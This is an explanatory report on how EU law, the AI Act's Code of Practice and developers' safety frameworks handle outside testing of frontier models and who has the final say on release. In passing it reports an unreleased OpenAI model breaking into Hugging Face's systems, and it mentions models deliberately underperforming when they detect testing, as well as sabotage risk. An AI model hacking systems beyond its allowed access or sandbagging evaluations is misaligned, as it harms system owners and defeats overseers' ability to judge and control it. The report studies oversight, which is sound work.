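# How AI laws treat outside testing of frontier models, and who makes the final safety decision

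## What is a threshold judgment, and how can a law give weight to an outside test?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (CSET, 2025). The Act's term for the large-scale harm that such models might cause is "systemic risk".

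A few companies build frontier models. Before a release, a company's staff test whether the new model could help someone do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The company then decides whether to release it. Recent laws and bills in the European Union and the United States bring outsiders into this process, usually as testers. These laws and bills differ greatly in what must happen after an outsider finds something.

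### From test to release

The company that trains and releases a model is its developer (EU law says "provider"). Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A framework centers on its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to a certain response if a model can do a certain thing.

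OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI may release a model at the High level only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

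OpenAI's process starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff run the tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group considers the scores as part of what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes doubts about the tests themselves. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation.

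If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write another report, on safeguards, and the group considers whether the remaining risk is low enough. When judging that risk, the group may take into account what rival companies have already released. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

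So the group has to decide whether the evidence shows that the model has reached a threshold, and whether the risk left over is acceptable. Together these make up the threshold judgment. Neither is a measurement, although both draw on measurements. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and no test score settles what counts as meaningful. OpenAI is not unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" came without conditions that anyone could measure. (They scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what companies do.)

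Developers sometimes admit that threshold judgments are difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

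### Four powers

A release decision involves four powers that are easy to confuse: setting the threshold, running the test, judging the result and deciding on release. OpenAI exercised all four within about a month in the summer of 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Two days later, it released Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety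 overview* (2026) lists the protections that accompanied the release, including stricter isolation during development and monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

The Critical threshold changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it, as OpenAI had designed it to. By the company's own estimate, monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing bill for the activity it monitored. But OpenAI itself decided that its protections were enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework that contained the threshold.

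The last of these, the power to set the threshold, gets less attention than the others. A developer that writes its own thresholds can also revise them. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. There can be good reasons to revise, since early thresholds were guesses and some were poor. Anthropic also defended the February rewrite by arguing that if one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. For that reason, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Still, an outside test against a threshold is worth less if the developer can change the threshold afterwards.

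Different parties can hold the four powers. An outsider can run the test and have no part in the other three, which is the usual arrangement today. A legislature could write the threshold into law and leave the developer to judge whether a model has reached it. A licensing authority could decide on release using others' findings, without running any tests itself. When a politician or a company announces "independent testing", often the only power that has moved to an outsider is running the test.

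### Outside tests, audits, codes and statutes

An external evaluation is a test of a model by people whom its developer neither employs nor controls. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Protocols for the assessments cover the scope of the work, disputes and publication. OpenAI entered into the arrangement voluntarily.

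Tests like these can be useful without legal force, because a developer that agrees there is a problem and can fix it does not need to be compelled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety problems that developers fixed after government testers found them before release. The testers were in Britain and at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

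The weakness shows when the developer disagrees. Brundage and colleagues also found that developers have considerable influence over when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published, and that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. None of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had promised to let outsiders write up their findings without interference. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has asked assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. That is sensible for a security hole, but harder to defend when the finding is a reason not to release the model at all, because the company may release the model before the assessors publish.

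An audit differs from an evaluation. In the narrow sense that matters for reading statutes, an audit checks whether a company follows its own framework or the law. A company can therefore pass an audit and still release a dangerous model if its thresholds are lax, or fail over missing paperwork even though its models are harmless. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" more broadly, to cover a company's claims, practices and systems together. They describe this as a goal and write that it does not yet fully exist.

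Rules also differ in whom they bind. A statute binds every company within its scope, while a voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it. The EU combines the two, since its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the compulsory AI Act. Under the Code, CSET notes, developers set their own acceptable level of risk in advance. California's SB 53 is a statute that requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. These are the two main approaches so far, and in both the developer writes much of the standard the law holds it to.

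### A test case

Rules that look alike can lead to different results when applied to a dispute, such as the following hypothetical one. An outside evaluator has tested a new model that a developer is about to release. In the evaluator's trial, some novices worked with the model and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The evaluator reports that the model gives novices substantial help with one step in making a biological weapon. The developer concludes from the same data that the model is below its threshold, and wants to release it.

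The developer and the evaluator can disagree without either of them lying. Suppose the threshold uses OpenAI's wording, so the model's help must be enough to enable novices to create a known biological threat. The developer can argue that help with one step doesn't enable anyone to do that if the other steps are as hard as ever. The evaluator can reply that this was the step that used to stop people. They can also disagree about what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a trial that uses today's search engines may understate the gain. Anthropic has a similar threshold with no baseline year, based on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The same trial result could meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

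A threshold judgment also depends on the burden of proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show their models had crossed a threshold. A developer that treats "cannot rule it out" as a yes would not dispute the evaluator's finding and would apply the stronger safeguards. The developer in the test case wants positive proof first. This choice matters a great deal because, in a framework like OpenAI's, a finding of "below threshold" can mean that no further safeguards are required.

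### Five questions for every rule

The test case gives five questions to put to any law, bill or agreement:

1. Must the outside test take place? Some rules require one. Others reward it, or only make the developer disclose whether there was one.
2. Must a regulator or the public see the result? A regulator may be able to act on a confidential report. The public can apply pressure, but only if it hears of the finding.
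3. Must the developer answer it? An answer here means written reasons for disagreeing, which somebody can check later.
4. Can it delay or stop the release? Timing matters a lot with this kind of danger. An order to withdraw the model a month later does not undo the help it has already given.
5. Who has the last word? If the evaluator and the developer still disagree at the end, one reading has to prevail.

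Without a law, developers set the rules for outside testing in their own frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the outside test takes place only if the company thinks the model warrants it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, with redactions where it sees a need, but does not promise to publish the evaluator's report or reply to the evaluator. The finding cannot delay the release, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, subject to the board. Anthropic promises more on publication. In some circumstances it must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy of its risk report and ask for public comments within 30 days. This applies mainly when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, so a dispute over biology alone might not qualify. The comments do not bind the company. Its chief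 executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination", although Anthropic says in the same document that it is probably best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

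## What does the EU Code of Practice require when outsiders test a model?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, and only the *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with frontier models. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission wrote it over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chapter makes outside testing the norm before a release, though the developer still judges what the test has shown. OpenAI's own framework, by contrast, lets the company decide whether a model warrants an outside test.

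A developer that signs the Code makes ten commitments under this chapter. Numbered measures spell them out, and appendices add technical detail. The duty to bring in outsiders is in an appendix, and the rules on what happens to their findings are spread across several measures.

### The duty to bring in outsiders

By default, Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to running its own tests. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk. Every developer must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also examine any other systemic risks it identifies. A developer might therefore need external evaluators for biological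 risks but not for manipulation, if one of the exceptions covers manipulation.

The outside test is part of a full risk assessment, which the developer must finish before putting the model on the EU market. If something later undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must repeat the assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still valid. Quick automated checks during training do not require outsiders.

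Henry Papadatos pointed out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market, which leaves a gap for models a company uses purely for its own AI research. On that reading, a developer would not have needed an outside test for a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, as long as it stayed unreleased.

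Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience in testing models, and have security procedures for handling what they learn. If they need confidential business information, they must also agree to protect it. In return, the developer owes them what its own testers get:

- adequate access to the model, which can include its internal workings, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the version with the fewest safeguards
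- relevant information, such as earlier test results and details of the training data
- enough time, for which the appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods
- enough computing power and engineering help to run tests at length and repeat them

Making all of this an obligation matters because evaluators have usually depended on a company's goodwill for it. The developer also may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because it could learn what the test contains and train the model to pass.

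The appendix requires demanding tests. Evaluators must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being tested.

Much of this depends on words like "adequate" and "appropriate", and the developer initially decides what they mean. But it must either tell the AI Office what access and resources the evaluators had or have the evaluators do so directly. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An evaluator given three days with a heavily restricted model could then report those limits.

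### The exception for similar models

A developer can skip the outside test for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Appendix 2 sets out how to show this. The developer first needs a reference model, which must meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report on it.
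2. The developer knows enough about how the model works, what it can do and how its safeguards operate.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error, on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Third, the developer must know of no other difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk. Where information is missing or measurements are rough, the developer must leave a wide safety margin.

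The exception is fairly narrow for the most important models, because a company's new flagship nearly always beats its predecessor on general benchmarks, which is usually why the company releases it. The exception suits smaller and cheaper versions, where repeating a month of biology tests would be wasteful.

A developer may use another company's model as a reference only if the developer has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). A rival's model will therefore rarely qualify. Under Appendix 2, a rival's release of a similar model does not by itself exempt a developer from the test. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, allows the company to consider what rivals have already released when it judges the remaining risk.

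The rules on reference models have two weaknesses. First, a model from before July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody outside its developer ever tested it. Second, the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The text does not clearly rule out a chain in which each model is slightly more capable than the last and then becomes the reference for the next one. The safety margin should limit how much capability can grow this way, but the developer sets the margin.

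The developer makes the comparison itself, without an outsider confirming it, and must justify it to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe", but "proven" is slightly too strong because the proof is the developer's own argument. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped. The new model can stay on the market meanwhile, unless the developer finds its risks unacceptable.

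### When no evaluator turns up

The other exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must have started looking early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer with no evaluators arranged would therefore need about eight weeks, four to search and four to test. That is a long time in this industry, so developers have good reason to arrange evaluators in advance.

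Failing to find an outside tester does not block the release, but the developer must "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice this means a larger safety margin. If the developer's own tests put the model just below a threshold, the lack of an outside check is a reason to treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold.

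The appendix does not specify how much larger the margin should be, so a developer could write one sentence about uncertainty and carry on as planned. It would have to justify the missing test to the AI Office, so only pretending to look for an evaluator carries some risk, especially if an evaluator can show that it applied and got no reply. Still, the duty is to consider the uncertainty, and outsiders find it hard to check whether a company has done so.

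The Code is also unclear about what happens when a developer and a capable evaluator cannot agree on terms. One of the qualifications is protecting confidential business information, so an evaluator that refuses a very broad secrecy agreement might count as unqualified. A developer could then end up with no evaluator because of its own demands. The AI Office could object that the developer never made a proper effort, but the text supports that objection only indirectly.

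### Who counts as independent

Under the chapter's glossary, an "independent external" person or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

This rules out a subsidiary, and presumably an evaluator in which the developer has a large stake. The status of ordinary paid work is less clear, because the glossary does not mention fees or set a percentage. A fee for a single test hardly makes an evaluator dependent, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer looks dependent in the everyday sense.

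The developer also picks the evaluator and has to explain its choice to the AI Office with reference to the qualifications. Those concern expertise, security and confidentiality, so an evaluator with a reputation for lenient reports can still meet them all. The chapter does not have the AI Office assign evaluators or draw up a list of approved ones.

### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, a wider group gets access once a model is on the market. The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the less protected version is valuable because safeguards can hide what a model can do, and attackers often find ways around them. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting applicants and can set stricter ones for this version.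 The exception for similar models also applies here.

The measure also protects these evaluators. The developer may look at their results only to assess and reduce the model's risks, and may not train on their tests without permission. The developer may not sue them or cut off their access in retaliation for testing the model or publishing what they find. They lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

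They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, which is a reasonable time to fix a security hole. A longer delay is allowed if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. A developer would most plausibly invoke this exception for a finding about biological weapons, and sometimes it would be right to, since a detailed report could work as a recipe. An evaluator could avoid much of the problem by publishing the conclusion without the method, but the measure does not explicitly give evaluators the right to do that.

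The 30-day limit is in the rules on monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent for evaluators who test a model before release, and what they may publish depends largely on their contracts. Evaluators whose findings could still affect the release decision therefore have a weaker right to publish them than those who test the model afterward.

### The developer judges the result

Commitment 4 covers the threshold judgment itself. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to set "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of thresholds, and to explain in its safety framework how they keep the risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be above the model's current level, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to write a higher one.

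Measurable tiers improve on the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks. A tier that mentioned only "meaningful" help to novices would be hard to defend under Measure 4.1. Specifying how many novices complete a certain task with and without the model's help would leave less room for dispute.

The developer then applies its tiers to the evidence, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, for example by gaining new tools, that the testers did not bring out its full ability, or that users find a way past the safeguards. At this stage, the developer must take into account what it gathered in its risk analysis, including the outside evaluators' test results.

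Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must make them acceptable first. Depending on what is necessary, this can mean holding back the model, restricting its use, withdrawing it or recalling it. The developer must then improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. These obligations all depend on the developer's own finding, so an evaluator's view that the risk is unacceptable does not trigger any of them.

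Papadatos regarded this discretion as a gap and contrasted it with aviation, where the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, decides how rare catastrophic accidents must be: fewer than one in every billion hours of flying. Papadatos conceded that regulators would struggle to set such limits for AI while the methods are so new. CSET saw some protection in the requirement that companies define the tiers in advance, since they cannot then adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release.

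That protection is limited because the developer can update its framework after confirming it. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. If it later updates the framework, it must log what it changed and why, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. A company could in principle raise a tier on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and show the AI Office the new text on Friday. It would leave a clear record of the change and would have to defend the new tier as state of the art, which may be enough to deter most companies.

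### Must the developer answer an adverse finding?

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. Measures 7.2 to 7.4 list what the report must contain, including several items that are relevant when the developer and an evaluator disagree.

Measure 7.2 calls for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and for the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also describe how it decided to proceed, and "whether and how" the outside evaluators' input informed the decision. If other outsiders had a say, such as a government, it must mention that too. (Measure 1.1 likewise has the developer describe in its framework any role that outsiders play in such decisions. It does not oblige the developer to give them one.)

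Under Measure 7.3, the report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the tests worked and how the testers scored them. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These requirements appear to cover outside tests as well as internal ones. If so, a developer cannot leave out an outside tester's result because it is unwelcome.

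Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to attach the evaluators' own reports, where available, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publication. A restrictive contract might therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office even if the office receives the raw results. The office would then lack the evaluator's explanation of why a result is worrying, which a table of scores may not provide.

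Suppose the evaluator's report is attached and concludes that the model is too dangerous to release. The developer writes that it considered the report, that the report did not change its decision, and that the model is below its tier for the reasons given elsewhere. The developer has probably complied with the Code's wording, because "whether and how" allows it to answer that the input made no difference. Measure 7.4 provides that attaching a report does not imply endorsing it, so the drafters clearly foresaw disagreement, but they did not require the developer to explain it.

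A duty to justify its own conclusion does not oblige a company to answer the evaluator's. The company can give a long account of its own tests and never say what it thinks is wrong with the evaluator's. One can argue for a stricter reading, because the recitals at the start of the chapter call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a justification is hardly "detailed" if it ignores the strongest evidence against it. An official at the AI Office would surely notice the omission, and a sensible developer would explain its disagreement even if the Code didn't require it.

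Timing weakens the report further. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may have no chance to read it before then. Measure 7.7 allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The interim report need not include the test results or the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may have to wait up to three weeks after release to see any evidence against the developer's case.

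The Code requires less disclosure to the public. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Papadatos counted public transparency among the Code's advances, while CSET thought the chapter did not offer much of it. The wording supports CSET's view, because a published summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and a developer could write one without mentioning that an evaluator disagreed.

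### How the drafts changed

Earlier versions of the Code gave outsiders a different and in some ways larger role. Under the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, developers were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The draft named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers. Experts might also review the developer's evidence, safeguards and safety framework. Developers would send the AI Office the same safety reports they used internally, before making the decisions those reports concerned. They would also state when a release needed input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office.

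The draft named the AI Office only as an example of a tester, and its clause on authorisation required developers to describe such arrangements but did not create any. The drafters also left basic questions open, including when outside testing was appropriate and who would be fit to do it. Still, the AI Office would have received the report before the release.

The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the draft went further than the AI Act. The Act's recital 114 mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which seems to let developers choose. The Decoder also doubted whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models.

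According to the notes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), developers feared that outside testing could become "a de facto pre-approval regime", while others insisted on mandatory testing before release. As a compromise, the drafters kept the test only for models that might add risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where the developer lacked the expertise or information to do the testing itself. They also moved the report's deadline to the moment of release and only encouraged developers to send it two weeks earlier. The notes state that developers "need not follow" assessors' recommendations.

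The clause that comes closest to requiring developers to answer outside assessors appeared in the same draft but not in the final chapter. It would have required developers to take outside assessments into account when deciding on a release, and to specify in the Model Report any disagreement with an assessor's recommendations or conclusions. The burden would have been small, since developers would still have been free to release the model. But the AI Office would have had a written statement of what was in dispute, which it could check against later events.

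The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) moved back towards mandatory testing. It commits developers to obtaining outside risk assessments before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe".

By the third draft, outside testing was perhaps the most disputed part of the Code. An industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that the drafters should encourage outside testing rather than require it. It based its legal argument on recital 114 of the AI Act. It also argued that qualified assessors are scarce and the science is still new, so compulsory tests would use up limited resources without clear benefit.

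Soder and Oueslati (2025) took the opposite view in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They wrote that testers of AI models have so much freedom in choosing methods that a company can bias the outcome, and that EU law already requires outside checks for syringes and boilers. But boilers can be tested against settled standards, and AI has few of them. Their comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act is closer. That law requires yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms, even though the assessors' profession was also new. Soder and Oueslati proposed outside testing by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

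The final text is close to that proposal, since 20 business days is four weeks. It also addresses part of the industry's practical argument, because a developer that cannot find an evaluator may still release its model. The legal argument had some merit, but the Code is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance with the Act in another way.

| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Final chapter (July 2025) |
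|---|---|---|---|
| Possible testers before release | Independent experts, for example the AI Office | The AI Office or other qualified assessors | Qualified independent evaluators |
| When the developer may go without | Not settled | No added risk and enough expertise in-house, or no assessor found | Model similarly safe or safer, or no evaluator found |
| Duty to state disagreement | No | Yes | No |
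| When the AI Office gets the report | Before the decision | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

In some ways, the final text is stricter on developers than the second draft. The second draft allowed a developer to compare its model with others on the EU market, while the final text makes it hard to use a rival's closed model for this. Under the second draft, a developer that couldn't find outside evaluators could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It must now also account for the extra uncertainty. Outside researchers gained too, because the second draft suggested a 60-day wait before they could publish, and the final text limits the wait to 30 business days.

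The third draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final appendix requires only the model evaluations. This is the change that matters most for the threshold judgment, because an outsider who assesses the risk gives an opinion on whether it is acceptable, while a model evaluator reports what the model can do. Evaluators may still offer that opinion, but the Code does not require a developer to obtain one.

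### The test case under the Code

In the test case, the developer disputes the evaluator's finding about one step in making a biological weapon. If that developer has signed the Code, the evaluator's trial was probably compulsory. Biological weapons are one of the four risks that every signatory must examine, and a model that substantially helps novices is unlikely to count as similar to a safe predecessor unless the predecessor gave the same help.

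The evaluator has good arguments under the Code. The chapter's description of biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at stages from design to use, which fits a finding that the model helps with one difficult step. The safety margin also supports the evaluator, because if the trial shows substantial help with one step, a cautious developer should ask whether more skilful prompting would have produced help with the next.

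But the evaluator can make these arguments only to the developer, which applies its own tier. If the tier requires help with the whole process, a finding about one step does not meet it. The developer would have to show that a tier defined this way keeps the risk acceptable, but it would write that explanation itself, and the Code does not require it to wait for the AI Office to accept the explanation before releasing the model.

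The developer then releases the model and sends its Model Report. The AI Office should get the trial's results, and the evaluator's report too if the contract permits. The Office will read whether the evaluator's input informed the decision, but perhaps not why the developer rejected the evaluator's conclusion. The public may read a summary that omits the dispute.

After the release, other evaluators can apply for access to the version with the fewest safeguards and repeat the trial. If they need 20 business days and the developer then delays publication for another 30, their findings appear ten weeks after the release, plus the time it takes to get access. A second adverse result might oblige the developer to update its report and reassess the model, because Measure 7.6 requires this when there are reasonable grounds to think the original justification no longer holds. The developer would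 again decide whether the risk is acceptable, and nobody can overrule it under the Code. The Commission's powers to demand access to a model or order a recall come from the AI Act, and it could not use them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

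## Can the European Commission overrule a developer that finds its own model acceptable?

Legally, the Commission can overrule the developer. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to test a model itself, form its own view of the risk, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers come from the AI Act, so they also cover developers that never signed the Code. In practice, the Commission is likely to act only after a model is on the market. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only its mildest power, requesting information.

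### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not mention outside testers. Recital 114 does, but it allows either internal or external testing, and recitals only help to interpret a law.

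The duty to bring in outsiders therefore comes from the Code. A developer that signs may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55. Article 55 gives a stronger protection, a "presumption of conformity", only to developers that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The regulator has to treat those developers as compliant unless it can show otherwise. Recital 117 makes the same distinction. The Commission can therefore conclude that a signatory has not mitigated the risk, even if the signatory has carried out every step in the Code.

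Until July 2026, the Commission could also have approved the Code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), a law amending the AI Act, removed that option. Under the new Article 56, the Commission assesses whether the Code covers the Act's duties and publishes its conclusion. It may write common rules only if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. Those rules could in principle set a level of risk that no developer may exceed, or oblige developers to answer an evaluator's findings. This is the clearest way for the Commission to take over setting thresholds.

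*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission (2025) describes that chapter as the one for Article 55, so xAI has made the same commitments on outside testing as the others. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

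Meta refused to sign the Code, so under Article 55 it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to Christoph, the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position should expect more requests for information and will need to supply more detail. Signing can also affect a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

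Meta could argue that thorough internal testing is an adequate alternative, because recital 114 allows it. The Commission could reply that outside testing has become part of the state of the art now that most of Meta's rivals have committed to it. Neither argument has gone to court. If Meta's argument is right, a company can avoid the duty to involve outsiders by not signing the code of practice.

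The law firm WSGR notes that developers have extra time, generally until August 2027, to make models comply if they put them on the market before August 2025.

### The Commission's powers

The table lists the powers in the order in which the Commission would normally use them.

| Provision | What it allows | Legal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Article 90 | The scientific panel, a body of outside experts, sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
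| Article 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the developer complies with the Act |
| Article 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The information from Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | The Commission requests measures to reduce the risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
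| Article 93 | The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | The Commission fines the developer | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to comply with a request |

The scientific panel has 60 members. It had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, an alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and the panel may include information it gathered on its own initiative. An outside evaluator can't issue an alert, but it could send its findings to the panel if its contract allows. The Commission may use its powers after an alert but doesn't have to, and it can also act without one.

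The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool for people "working with" developers, a phrase that might include evaluators as well as employees. The tool takes reports of possible violations of the Act, so an evaluator would have to present a disagreement about risk as a breach of a legal duty.

The Commission's easiest power to use is requesting information under Article 91. It does not need to suspect a violation, and the developer must answer. This could close a gap in the Code, which lets a developer leave an evaluator's report out of the file it sends to the AI Office if a confidentiality agreement prevents sharing it. The Commission can ask for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, and the report would seem to qualify. It could also ask the developer to explain in writing why it rejected the evaluator's conclusion. A developer that gave a misleading answer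 would risk a fine.

### The Commission's own tests

Under Article 92, the Commission no longer has to rely on the developer's account. The AI Office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states, and may then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the computers that run it, with the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also have the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Few outside evaluators get comparable access through voluntary arrangements.

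The Commission also chooses the experts, whereas under the Code the developer picks its own evaluator. The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A developer may object to an appointed expert, but only on the ground that the expert fails the legal criteria, such as independence or expertise.

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against a real problem, but it could also count against many of the best-qualified people, since organisations learn to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that make them. Christoph described the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin even before the rule existed. The regulation does not ban experts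 with such contracts, so the Commission has some discretion.

### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission overrule a developer. The Commission may "request" measures, but a developer that ignores a request can be fined, so the request works as an order.

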